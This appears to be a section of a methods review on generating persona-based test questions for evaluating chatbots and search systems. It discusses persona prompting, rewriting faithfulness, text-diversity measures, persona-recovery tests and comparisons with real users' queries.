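Describing how a person writes tends to work better than describing what the person is like. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had models play eight customers, such as an anxious inquirer and a busy multitasker, in conversations with five customer-service bots. One version of each persona listed traits, such as "Hesitant" and "Apologetic", with some sample phrases. The other version specified a level, from none to high, for features of the writing such as hedging, politeness and capital letters, and added rules against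 sounding like an assistant.

Konnelly and colleagues then counted these features and checked whether the customers ranked in the intended order, for example whether those meant to hedge most did so. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, gpt-5-mini scored 0.15 with traits and 0.57 with levels, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.24 and 0.63. Six of the ten model set-ups improved with levels. The other four, all using Google models, stayed near zero with either version, so an evaluator needs to test the generator they plan to use. In a further test, removing the rules against assistant habits lowered gpt-5-mini's score with levels from 0.62 to 0.49, still well above its 0.18 with traits.

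The trait descriptions failed most on features that assistants rarely use. Abbreviations such as "lol" disappeared, and three of the models used capitals in the opposite way from what was intended. Politeness hardly changed between the two versions, presumably because the models were already polite. Setting levels had problems too. Some customers kept repeating "Thank you so much!" or began sentences with "um", and those meant to have few distinctive habits were still hard to tell apart.

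Topic also affected another of the study's measures, the probability that two conversations by one customer are more alike than two by different customers. Every customer worked through the same five scenarios with each bot, so Konnelly and colleagues took 0.5 as the score for a model that ignores the persona. But two conversations by one customer never share a scenario, while a fifth of the pairs from different customers do. If sharing a scenario always makes conversations more alike, a model that ignores the persona would score about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The Google models scored between 0.40 and 0.48, which is consistent with the persona having little or no effect.

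In *RAGtifier*, Cofala, Xion and colleagues (2025) noticed while preparing for the LiveRAG competition that DataMorgana also worked better with descriptions of behaviour, though they give no figures. When they simulated a spy, describing him as omitting information and giving misleading details produced questions closer to what they wanted than defining what a spy does. By the same reasoning, "doesn't know that free prescriptions can require a certificate" should work better than "has low health literacy", and it gives the asker something different to ask about.

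The more precisely an evaluator specifies how a persona writes, the more the test depends on that description being accurate. If every persona with little education makes spelling mistakes, a lower score for that group may only show that the model handles misspelled questions poorly. LiveRAG avoids this by making spelling a separate category and drawing it independently of the user, so experts can make spelling mistakes too.

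But drawing categories separately can produce contradictions. LiveRAG's categories can call for a search query of fewer than seven words that is also very polite, opens with a statement about the asker and explicitly requests a detailed answer. The generator can't meet all of these requirements, so at least one label will be wrong unless the filter catches the question. Filice and colleagues didn't enforce consistency between categories in the early version they describe. An evaluator who adds such a check should avoid removing personas that are merely unusual, such as a retired barrister who can't attach a file to an email.

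The generator can also include biographical details that a question doesn't need. "As a retired bus driver, I'd like to know if I can get a bus pass" gives the tested model both a style and a stated trait, which mixes links (b) and (c). The detail may also change the answer, if the model discusses staff travel schemes. The generator's prompt should therefore list the facts that may appear in the question separately from the background that may not.

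### PersonaFactory

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a system that deals with several of these problems. The system makes training data and has produced about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. But its main step is rewriting a person's messages for a persona, which a test builder also needs to do.

The system starts from a bank of 743,010 personas. Each has a background, including age, region, job, education and digital fluency, and a separate description of how the person types. The typing description has fixed entries for capitals, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typing errors, message structure and greetings. Doan and colleagues chose jobs independently of region because an earlier version made too many Swiss personas watchmakers or software engineers. A judge model checked the profiles and kept about 95% of them.

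Only 7.9% of the personas have low digital fluency, so a test of that trait would have to oversample those personas. The generator inferred typing habits from age, education, digital fluency and first language, so any link between age and typing errors in the bank is an assumption rather than an observation of how older people type.

Next, the system pairs each existing conversation with a persona. In one mode, it chooses a persona who speaks the language and whose location or background suits the topic. This made the persona's style easier to express. A judge model found the style in 72.5% of rewrites with matched personas and 50.4% with random personas who spoke the same language. In a test, though, matching would again confound persona with topic, since farmers would get the farming questions. An evaluator should give every persona the same seed conversations, even if this weakens the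 style.

Before rewriting a message, the program masks quoted text, code, web addresses and numbers, then restores them afterwards. If the rewrite drops a masked item, the program tries again. It leaves the message unchanged if the task depends on exact wording, as a translation does, or if the rewrite is less than half as long as the original. About 6% of the users' messages stayed unchanged. In a test, those questions would be labeled with a persona but show no trace of it, so the evaluator should count them for each group.

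The rewriting prompt requires the model to keep the request and its language the same, while adding one or two touches of the persona's style. It bans openings such as "Certainly!" and facts from the persona's background. The system then writes new assistant replies, which a test doesn't need.

Describing in detail how a persona types made rewritten prompts much more likely to show that persona's style. Doan and colleagues rewrote 800 prompts using different amounts of information about the same personas. With no persona, the judge found the persona's style in 3.1% of rewrites. A one-sentence description like those in Persona Hub raised this only to 5.5%, while the full profile raised it to 69.2%. An evaluator who adds "a moving company driver" to a rewriting prompt can therefore expect little change in style.

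Rewriting a message for a persona sometimes changed what it asked for. A lenient check found that 96.6% of rewrites in the full collection preserved the request, but a stricter check found that only 74.0% asked for exactly the same thing. Another 18.5% added content, 4.1% dropped some and 3.5% changed the scope. One message asked for a poem about the cosmos, and its persona was a Vietnamese factory worker. The rewrite compared the feeling to watching a phone-repair video and dropped the request to explore our place in the universe. Most changes were less serious, and the core request survived in 97.2% of messages.

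Some additions had nothing to do with the persona. One of the two rewriting models, Ministral-3-14B, added content to 8.9% of messages when it had no persona, while the other, Gemma-4-31B, added none. Without neutral variants, an evaluator using Ministral could mistake such additions for effects of the persona.

Some traits were also harder to express than others. Rewrites for personas who write long messages were typically 1.56 times the original length, but those for personas who write short ones stayed at 1.00 times, probably because the instruction to keep every detail left little to cut. The rewrites tended to exaggerate the personas' habits. In a later trial, limiting each message to two features such as emoji, slang and greetings made the rewrites more natural, but lowered the share that showed the persona's style from about 64% to between 53% and 58%.

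Doan and colleagues used four models to rewrite requests, varying one trait at a time, such as age, education or digital fluency. The share of rewrites that adopted the requested style stayed between 80% and 82% for every trait, but ranged from 61% to 96% across the models. The model that adopted the style most often preserved the original request in only about 38% of its rewrites, the lowest share of the four. If one generator writes the older askers' questions and another writes the younger askers', differences between the generators could easily outweigh any effect of age. Each generator should therefore write questions for every persona.

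## Checking whether the questions differ in substance or only in wording

Once the generator has written a question for every persona, the evaluator can examine the questions before any tested model answers them. The fastest checks count words and can cover a million questions in minutes, but they can't distinguish a new request from a reworded old one, so a person or a judge model also has to read the questions.

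Take two pairs of questions:

- "Am I old enough for a free bus pass?" and "Have I reached the qualifying age for concessionary bus travel?"
- "Can I apply for a bus pass online?" and "Can I apply for a bus pass by post?"

The two questions in the first pair ask for the same thing in different words, while those in the second use almost the same words to ask for things that need different answers. A check on substance should find more variation in the second pair.

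### Measures of wording

*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of questions, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The first pair contains 17 two-word sequences, all different, so its distinct-2 is 1. The second pair contains 15, of which 9 are different, so its distinct-2 is 0.6. A higher score means more variety, so distinct-2 rates the first pair as more varied, even though the questions in the second pair differ more in substance.

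The evaluator has to pool the questions before counting unique words. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes simulated users who talk to interview systems about travel and sweets. One of its tables gives 5,723 unique words for half of the dialogues, 5,401 for the other half and 11,124 for the whole set. The total is the sum of the halves, so it counts a word twice if it occurs in both halves, and it can't show how similar the halves are.

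*Self-BLEU* adapts BLEU, a machine translation measure of how many of one text's sequences of one to four words also occur in another. It averages BLEU over pairs of texts in the set, and a high score means repetition. The second pair of bus pass questions scores about 0.73 and the first pair scores 0. Questions on different topics share few long sequences, so it makes sense to compare only the variants of one seed question, as *SPA* (2026) does with rewritten articles.

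The *compression ratio* is the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. A variant replaces each word with its part of speech before compressing, so it detects repeated grammatical patterns. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) found that the compression ratio correlates strongly with measures like distinct-n, so reporting both adds little. They recommend adding Self-BLEU and *self-repetition*, the logarithm of how often a text's four-word sequences occur in the other texts.

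In Shaib and colleagues' formula, a high compression ratio means the text is repetitive, whereas *SPA* uses a low ratio to mean the same thing. An evaluator who borrows someone's code can check which convention it follows by running it on a file that repeats one question a thousand times.

Length distorts most of these measures. Shaib and colleagues found that news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76 words, had a ratio of 2.37. The shortened articles therefore looked more varied. For the same reason, a persona who adds greetings could look more repetitive than one who types six words. *SPA* cuts every text to exactly 100 words and drops any that are shorter. Most test questions have fewer than 100 words, so comparing questions of similar length is more practical.

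### Reading grade and similarity of meaning

Reading-grade formulas estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The Flesch–Kincaid grade is

0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

"Am I old enough for a free bus pass?" has 9 words and 10 syllables, which gives a grade of 1.0. "Have I reached the qualifying age for concessionary bus travel?" has 10 words and 18 syllables, which gives about 9.5. Replacing "concessionary" with "free" would lower that by almost five grades. Because one word can change the grade this much, a single short question is very weak evidence, and the evaluator should compare averages over many questions. The formula also ignores grammar and spelling, so it can't show whether a persona leaves out words or misspells them.

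Embedding similarity reflects meaning more closely. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two questions' embeddings, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is near 1 when the questions are close in meaning. But topic strongly affects this score, so the online and by-post questions are likely to score as near-duplicates. Two identical requests could score lower than that pair if one includes an irrelevant aside about the asker's job.

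### Coding what each question asks

The most direct check is to read each question and write down what it asks for, what facts it supplies, and what the asker assumes or already knows. Here are a neutral variant and two invented persona variants of the question about a free bus pass at 62 in Cardiff:

| Question | Asked | Facts supplied | Assumed or known |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I live in Cardiff and I'm 62. Can I have a free bus pass?" (neutral) | Whether the asker qualifies | Age, city | Age matters |
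| "62, cardiff, can i get a free bus pass yet" (Carys) | Whether the asker qualifies | Age, city | Age matters |
| "I'm 62 and in Cardiff. Which office do I go to for my bus pass?" (Gwen) | Where to apply | Age, city | She qualifies, and an office handles it |

Carys's question has the same codes as the neutral one, so it differs only on the surface. Gwen's differs in two columns.

The evaluator can use the codes to estimate how often the persona changes the substance of a question. For example, 22 of 100 questions written for Gwen might have different codes from the neutral variant of the same seed. If two neutral variants of the same seed also have different codes in 8 of 100 cases, the persona accounts for about 14 of the 22 differences. Without the second neutral variant, the evaluator would attribute all 22 differences to the persona.

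A judge model can do the coding, but the results depend heavily on its instructions. Doan and colleagues ran a strict check and a lenient check on PersonaFactory's rewrites, and the lenient check passed 91.5% of the messages that the strict one flagged as changed.

One of the flagged messages began as a question about free or cheap things to do in Genk, Belgium. In the rewritten version, a Viennese persona ruled out museums, asked for long-established places that few people know about, and wanted a photo as proof for any café. An evaluator would have to decide whether these requirements reflect a legitimate difference between askers or the generator made them up, but the two questions need different answer keys either way.

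Coders also disagree with each other, and raw agreement rates can make them look more reliable than they are. Doan and colleagues had four judge models decide whether each of 100 rewrites had adopted its persona's style. Two of the judges gave the same verdict 87% of the time, but one passed 93% of the rewrites and the other 92%, so they would have agreed on about 86% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.869 − 0.860) / (1 − 0.860), or about 0.06. On the stricter coding of requests, a second judge model agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.59. Two of the paper's authors labelled 100 messages by hand and agreed at a kappa of 0.60 on whether the request had changed. Both values indicate moderate agreement, which is probably about as much as a test builder can expect.

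### What neutral variants add

Neutral variants, which are rewritten without a persona, show how much of a change comes from rewriting alone. Doan and colleagues measured this on 800 prompts. The neutral variants had an average embedding similarity to the original prompts of 0.969, and adding a one-sentence persona lowered it to 0.948. About three-fifths of the drop from a perfect similarity of 1 therefore occurred without a persona.

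The one-sentence persona raised the edit distance (roughly the share of characters that differ from the original) from 0.109 to 0.195, but the share of rewrites in which the judge found the persona's style rose by only about two percentage points. Comparing with neutral variants can show that a persona changed something, but the evaluator needs another test to tell whether the change has much to do with the person described.

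### Can a reader tell who is asking?

In a *persona-recovery test*, a reader sees questions without their persona labels and picks the persona behind each one from a list. The reader can be a person, a judge model or a trained classifier. If the reader does no better than chance, the questions contain no sign of the persona that this reader can detect.

Suppose the evaluator has 30 seed questions and four personas, who are young or old and have high or low digital literacy. The generator rewrites each seed for each persona, which makes 120 questions. The reader sees them one at a time in random order and guesses as follows:

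| Actual asker | Guess: young, high | Guess: young, low | Guess: old, high | Guess: old, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, high | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Young, low | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Old, high | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Old, low | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

The reader picks the right persona 48 times out of 120, or 40%. Guessing among the four personas would give 25%, so the personas seem to show in the text. The reader gets digital literacy right 96 times, or 80%, but age only 60 times, or 50%, which is no better than chance. The questions therefore don't reflect the persona's age, which isn't visible from the overall score.

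To check whether 48 matches could be luck, the evaluator shuffles the four labels within each seed, recounts the matches with the reader's guesses, and repeats this about a thousand times. The shuffles average 30 matches and rarely give more than 41, so 48 is unlikely to be chance. Because the labels are shuffled within each seed, the reader also gains nothing by recognising topics.

Comparing results with shuffled labels matters more when the groups differ in size. If 90% of the questions come from people with high digital literacy, a reader who always answers "high" will be right 90% of the time. That reader would also score 90% on shuffled labels, so the score doesn't show that the groups' questions differ, even though it is well above 50%.

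A high recovery rate has several possible causes. The generator may have written "as a retired bus driver" into the question, or the reader and the generator may share a stereotype, such as that people with little education can't spell. The reader may also be relying entirely on style. To check for this, the evaluator can have a model restate every question in plain, uniform language and run the test again. If recovery of digital literacy falls from 80% to 50%, the difference was probably all in the wording. If it stays well above chance, the askers want, know or assume different things. The check works only if the restatements keep the details, so someone should review a sample of them.

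Doan and colleagues tried to recover the persona's punctuation habits from the rewritten text alone and succeeded in 59.8% of cases. In a well-chosen control, where the generator had seen the persona's background but not the description of how the person types, they succeeded in 33.9%.

### Two experiments on variety

Researchers have applied the wording measures to persona-written questions more often than they have tested recovery. Kambhatla and colleagues compared two human-written instruction sets, Dolly and no_robots, with two sets that models wrote from personas in Persona Hub. One of the model-written sets was made for Persona Hub itself and the other for Tülu 3, a project that trains open models.

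| Instructions | Compression ratio | Same, parts of speech | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | BERTScore similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (people) | 2.58 | 5.84 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| no_robots (people) | 2.47 | 5.13 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Persona Hub | 2.84 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 | 3.20 | 6.30 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

N-gram diversity is the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4, so a higher score means more variety. In the other columns, a lower score means more variety. Kambhatla and colleagues call the persona-written sets uniformly worse, and in the table each persona-written set does score worse than both human sets on all five measures.

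The gap is widest on the measures of repeated phrases. BERTScore, the only one of the five measures that uses embeddings, shows a gap of 0.04 to 0.06. It is hard to say whether that is large or small, because Shaib and colleagues found that BERTScore varies little between texts, ranging only from 0.67 to 0.70 across nine sources of news writing.

It is also unclear whether the personas caused the repetition. The comparison has no set written without personas, and it doesn't report the length of the instructions, which affects most of the measures. The Tülu instructions also contain stock formatting requirements. One in *tulu sentences*, a dataset derived from them, asks how knowledge of child development can improve educational toys, then requires three keywords in capitals and two paragraphs separated by a row of carets. If many instructions contain requirements like these, they will share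 phrases whatever the persona.

In a separate experiment, Kambhatla and colleagues measured answers. They gave models 100 creative-writing prompts and asked them to respond as one of 100 people from Persona Hub, so these were role personas. A detailed persona might be "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and its coarse version just "a PR manager". Some prompts also limited the length of the answer to roughly that of a human answer to the same prompt. The compression ratios for the two largest models were:

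| Persona | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, length limit | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B, length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.36 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 2.57 |
| Coarse | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.71 | 2.51 |
| Detailed | 2.27 | 2.20 | 2.71 | 2.51 |

Adding detail to the persona lowered the ratio by 0.03 or 0.04 for DeepSeek and not at all for Llama. Limiting the length lowered it by 0.06 or 0.07 for DeepSeek and by 0.20 for Llama. The published version of the study, *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, concludes that detail adds very little compared with a length limit. Some of the limit's apparent benefit may come from the measure, since shorter texts tend to score as more varied.

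Adding any persona helped DeepSeek about as much as the limit did. Llama's compression ratio improved slightly with a persona, but its self-repetition got worse, rising from 1.89 with no persona to 2.50 with a detailed one.

When DeepSeek answered the same prompt with a detailed persona and with a coarse one, the two answers had an average embedding similarity of 0.79, and the similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. A detailed seed question may also override the persona when a generator rewrites it, though this experiment didn't test that.

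### Search queries from a scientist, a child and a nurse

In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller check that included neutral variants and human readers. They took 129 search queries from two public test collections and had GPT-4 rewrite each one three times for each of 18 profiles, producing 6,966 variants. Six profiles were personas, such as Emily the scientist, Noah the curious child and Anne the retired nurse. Eight were user groups that share one property, such as experts or people who search by voice. The other four described no user and only changed the text, by paraphrasing, reordering the words, misspelling them, or switching between keywords and natural language. GPT-4 also wrote 387 neutral variants from the same prompt without a profile.

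For the query "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea", Emily's version was "Coping strategies for nausea resulting from antibiotic use" and the non-native speaker's was "What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick".

The profiles changed the wording more than neutral rewriting did. Alaofi and colleagues measured the overlap between each variant and its seed by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The overlap averaged 0.32 across the profiles. Every profile except non-native speakers had significantly lower overlap than the neutral variants.

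Two people then judged about a tenth of the variants. One task was to say whether a variant meant the same as its seed, and the other was to say who was more likely to have written it. The table gives the share of variants that passed for the eight user groups:

| User group | Same meaning as seed | Fits the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 97% | 100% |
| Mobile | 92% | 95% |
| Senior | 82% | 85% |
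| Native speaker | 84% | 84% |
| Expert | 72% | 79% |
| Child | 67% | 74% |
| Novice | 84% | 70% |
| Non-native speaker | 92% | 62% |

For the six personas, at least 92% of variants kept the meaning, and between 55% (Priya) and 87% (Emily) fitted the profile. A variant passed the meaning test only if both annotators accepted it, so the failures include disagreements between annotators as well as changes of substance. For example, the journalist Ahmed's variant of "how much money do I need in Bangkok" was about the budget for a reporter's work trip. That counts as drift in a search test, but a test builder who wants askers with different circumstances might want it.

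The second column is hard to interpret because annotators chose between the right profile, a wrong one and "equally likely", and "equally likely" counted as correct. If GPT-4 had ignored the senior profile completely and both annotators noticed, they would answer "equally likely" every time, and the profile would score 100%. If they guessed at random instead, each would give an accepted answer two times in three, and the profile would score 2/3 × 2/3 = 44%. A high score therefore means that little in the queries contradicts the profile, not that a reader could recover the profile from them. Alaofi and colleagues say that they didn't intend to measure how distinguishable the personas were, but a persona test needs that measurement. They released the annotations, so others could recount them with "equally likely" as a separate answer.

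The lowest score, Priya's, is also weak evidence even of compatibility. The published percentages are consistent with 21 successes out of 38, and annotators choosing at random would do at least that well about one time in eight.

The automatic measures help show which profiles are visible in the queries. The voice group's queries were significantly longer than those of other groups, and the mobile group's were significantly shorter. On the Flesch–Kincaid grade, the expert group's queries were harder to read than everyone else's and the child group's were easier. Among the personas, Emily's queries were the hardest to read and Noah's the easiest. Native and non-native speakers' queries had about the same readability, although Alaofi and colleagues had expected non-native speakers to write simpler ones. The senior group's queries didn't stand out in readability either, even though the group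 has one of the highest scores for fitting its profile.

Readability scores did not capture some features of the non-native speakers' queries. These queries used a smaller range of words than the native speakers' did, and some left out a word, as in "make feel sick", which has almost no effect on a reading grade.

Alaofi and colleagues then ran the queries through 15 search systems and scored how well each system ranked relevant passages in its top ten results. Queries from the child group got the worst results. In the newer of the two collections, queries from the non-native speaker and novice groups also did significantly worse than the original queries, while those from the native speaker and expert groups did better.

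The ranking of the systems changed only moderately between profiles. Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, averaged between 0.69 and 0.77 for pairs of profiles, so 12% to 16% of the pairs of systems swapped places. One system was almost never significantly better for one profile and significantly worse for another. The profiles mostly made the queries harder or easier for every system.

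These results compare the profiles with the original queries rather than the neutral variants, so they include any effect of having GPT-4 rewrite the query. The child profile also included an instruction to misspell words, and a third of the sampled child queries failed the test of meaning. The low score for this profile may therefore be due more to misspellings and changes in meaning than to how search systems treat children.

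### Which traits reach the text

Traits showed most clearly when they came with an obvious way of writing. Voice queries are long, mobile queries are short, experts use technical terms and children use simple ones. Doan and colleagues could recover punctuation habits because the generator was given a description of them. The persona's background was much less visible, partly because their prompt told the generator to keep it out of the message.

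Broader traits had weaker effects. Being a non-native speaker changed vocabulary slightly but did not change readability. In *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems*, adding personality traits to the personas may not have changed how the simulated users talked. None of these studies gives good evidence that age alone affects a question when the generator isn't told how age should affect it.

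If readers can't recover a trait from the questions and the coding shows no difference either, a test that gives the model only the question doesn't test that trait, and the evaluator should report it as untested. A trait that shows only in style can still be used to test whether style changes the answer, as Truong and colleagues found it does. To test whether a model gives people what their circumstances call for, the evaluator needs questions that include those circumstances.

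## Comparing generated questions with those real people ask

A generator can write many different questions that don't resemble the ones people ask. Suppose it writes 200 different questions about bus passes, each a polite, complete sentence giving the asker's age and town. The set could score well for diversity. But if half of real askers just type "bus pass", none of the 200 questions tests whether the model would ask those people where they live.

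Diversity measures compare generated questions only with each other. Comparing them with real questions can also show whether the generator includes things that people rarely write or leaves out things that they often write.

### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first needs a *human reference*, a set of questions that people wrote. Logs from a live service are closest to real use, but they can contain personal details and rarely record the askers' traits. Recruited volunteers can report their traits, but the instructions they get affect what they write. The reference should also come from the same kind of system as the one being tested, because people write differently to a search box than to a chatbot.

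Length and form are easy to compare by counting words, greetings, full sentences and uses of "I". Comparing embeddings can show broader differences if both sets of questions cover the same topics. It also helps to compare questions from two groups of real people, since a generator can't be expected to match people more closely than they match each other.

None of this shows whether a question is faithful, so someone also has to check that separately.

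### Nine ways to ask for a car

In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) tested whether persona prompts make generated queries more like real ones. They were training parsers for Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace. These parsers are small models that turn a typed query into search filters, so the study doesn't test chatbots.

Each query started from a list of constraints, such as a make, a maximum price and a type of seller, drawn from 47 possible fields. Six language models turned the lists into 118,098 queries using nine types of prompt. The plain prompt gave only the constraints. Three kinds of instruction could be added to it:

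- personality, which described a way of writing, such as polite or hesitant
- adjectives, which suggested words like "reliable" or "decent"
- syntax, which asked for a form such as a noun phrase, a string of keywords or a question

The plain prompt and every combination of these instructions made up eight types. The ninth described a demographic persona, using a postcode area and 3 to 15 facts about people there, such as age bands and shopping habits. Each model worked from the same constraint lists for all nine types, so topic can't explain differences between the types.

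Annotators wrote the human reference queries in two ways. They wrote 1,058 to match scenario cards, each based on a constraint list. For the other 156, they wrote any query they liked and then set the website's filters to fit it. Ventirozos and colleagues also took 15,304 queries from a month of live searches.

| | Synthetic | Annotators | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 17.6 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
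| Median length in words | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Two words or fewer | 0.9% | 0.4% | 47.3% |
| Mean constraints, on 23 shared fields | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Most live queries are simple lookups of a car, such as "Mitsubishi outlander". The synthetic queries had to express about twice as many constraints, and it is hard to fit five constraints into three words. An evaluator who wants questions of realistic length therefore has to start with seed questions as simple as the ones people ask.

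The four prompt types that included syntax instructions produced the most varied queries on average, but the effect depended on the generator. Adding syntax instructions to the plain prompt lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's Self-BLEU from 0.591 to 0.440, which means less repetition, but raised Qwen3's from 0.524 to 0.645. Demographic descriptions alone increased diversity only slightly, raising distinct-2 by 0.007 without improving Self-BLEU.

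Ventirozos and colleagues also compared embeddings. They summarised each set of queries by its average direction and how tightly the embeddings cluster around it, then calculated the divergence between the summaries. The nine prompt types scored between 813 and 945 against live traffic, where a lower score means a closer match. Adding syntax lowered the score in all four matched comparisons, by 61 to 116 points. Adding personality or adjectives had mixed effects.

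Even the closest prompt type didn't match live queries very closely. Its queries averaged 17.3 words, and 88% of them contained an operator word such as "under" or "from", compared with 17% of live queries. The summary is also coarse, since two sets of queries can have the same centre and spread but cover different things.

The prompts ranked differently depending on how the human reference was collected. In the table, a rank of 1 is closest to the reference. The last column covers a separate check of the queries that every parser failed.

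| Added to the prompt | Scenario cards | Free-form | Live | Failed queries labelled hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, adjectives, syntax | 1 | 1 | 1 | 42% |
| Personality, syntax | 2 | 2 | 2 | 42% |
| Adjectives, syntax | 5 | 3 | 3 | 40% |
| Syntax | 7 | 4 | 4 | 38% |
| Demographic persona | 3 | 5 | 5 | 37% |
| Nothing | 9 | 6 | 6 | 32% |
| Personality | 6 | 8 | 7 | 28% |
| Personality, adjectives | 4 | 7 | 8 | 37% |
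| Adjectives | 8 | 9 | 9 | 33% |

The nine types form 36 pairs. The ranking based on free-form queries orders only one pair differently from the ranking based on live queries, while the ranking based on scenario cards orders nine differently. The cards led annotators to write longer queries, mostly in the first person, which made the demographic and personality prompts look more realistic than they were.

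A similar problem affects the parser results. Every added instruction raised the parsers' score on the annotators' queries, from 76.0 out of 100 with the plain prompt to between 76.9 and 79.6. Closeness to the scenario-card queries predicted this score well, with a rank correlation of −0.917, but closeness to live traffic predicted it poorly, at −0.350. However, 87% of the queries in the parser test came from scenario cards, so the strong correlation mainly shows that parsers score better when their training data resembles the test. The team never scored the parsers on live queries.

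### What the 37% refers to

To check faithfulness, Ventirozos and colleagues ran 30 trained parsers on 9,000 held-out synthetic queries. For 927 of these, no parser recovered the constraints perfectly. Three judge models then compared each of these 927 with its constraint list, and the majority labelled 345 (37%) as hallucinated, meaning that the query dropped, added or changed a constraint.

The 37% applies only to the hardest tenth of the sample, where unfaithful queries are probably more common, so it is not an error rate for the whole corpus. The judges didn't check the other 8,073 queries, which could include mistakes that the parsers had learned to predict.

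The judges also flagged more queries than a person did. One of the authors labelled 100 of the 927 by hand and found 25 hallucinated. A majority of the judges flagged 24 of those and 16 others. The author's labels first matched the majority's in 72 cases. The author then rechecked the cases where all three judges disagreed with the author's label, which raised agreement to 83, so the two sets of labels aren't fully independent.

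Dropped constraints were the most common fault, and the syntax instructions that made queries more realistic seem partly responsible. Noun phrases and strings of keywords tend to omit words like "under", which show whether £5,000 is a maximum or a minimum. In the failed queries, these two forms had hallucination rates of 43% and 42%, compared with 26% for noun phrases that kept their prepositions.

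Real people also omit such words, and a chatbot has to handle questions without them. But grading the answer against a constraint that the question no longer contains is a mistake, so an evaluator who wants terse questions should write the answer key from the finished question rather than the original constraints.

Another fault was that details from demographic personas ended up in the questions as extra requirements. Given a constraint list with no price or location, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "cheapest Volvo XC40 SUV 2018 or newer within 30 miles of Doncaster". The town and the interest in low prices came from the persona.

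### Simulated and real chatbot users

Two other studies from 2026 compare simulated users with real ones over whole conversations. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. The researchers gave each real user's goal, without a demographic persona, to 24 simulators and had them talk to a chatbot.

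Another model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and gave feedback. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one. Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where P and Q are the two sets of cluster shares, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the sum over clusters of P × log(P/M). It is 0 when the shares are identical.

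When real users were compared with other real users who had similar goals, they scored 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulators scored 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, and the best one on writing had trained on data that overlapped with the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best simulator on coding, rarely wrote terse messages or gave blunt orders, and it produced too many greetings and thanks.

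When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because the shared goals led to similar words and subjects.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. Their 0-to-100 index combines how users behave, how often the customer-service agent succeeds with them, and how they rate it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated customers gave all their information at once and rarely complained about mistakes. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people, so testing with them would overstate the agent's performance.

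A simulator can also do well in one setting and badly in another. HumanLM-opinion, for example, came within 0.001 of the best score on Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations but scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index. An evaluator should therefore test a generator on the kind of question it will write.

### How social class shows in real prompts

We can tell whether a persona resembles the group it represents only by comparing its questions with that group's, not with those of users in general. This requires a dataset that records who wrote each question. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in the UK and US and collected 6,482 prompts they had written to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower, middle and upper class.

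Lower-class participants wrote the longest prompts, averaging 27.0 words, compared with 22.3 for the middle class and 18.4 for the upper class. A generator that gives poorer personas short, simple questions would reverse this pattern. However, the participants chose their own topics, so the difference may come from what they asked for rather than how they wrote.

Other differences in style were small. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), average word scores ranged from 2.66 for the lower class to 2.57 for the upper class. Greetings and similar phrases appeared in 6.3% of lower-class prompts and 4.3% of upper-class ones. This gap in greetings was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents greetings and thanks as a class difference.

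A simple classifier that guessed class from the words in a prompt had a macro-F1 score of 39. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives the three classes equal weight. Bassignana and colleagues compare this score with 25 for always guessing the largest class. But random guesses in proportion to class size would score about 33, so the words in a prompt are only a weak guide to class.

The differences in what people asked were easier to see. When asking about money, one lower-class participant wanted to reduce a debt, while an upper-class participant asked how long to invest. A generator that changes only the style of a seed question would not produce such differences.

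The participants were online survey workers, who probably use chatbots more than most people. Some may have invented prompts for the survey. Lower-class participants used chatbots less often, so a random sample of chatbot logs would under-represent them.

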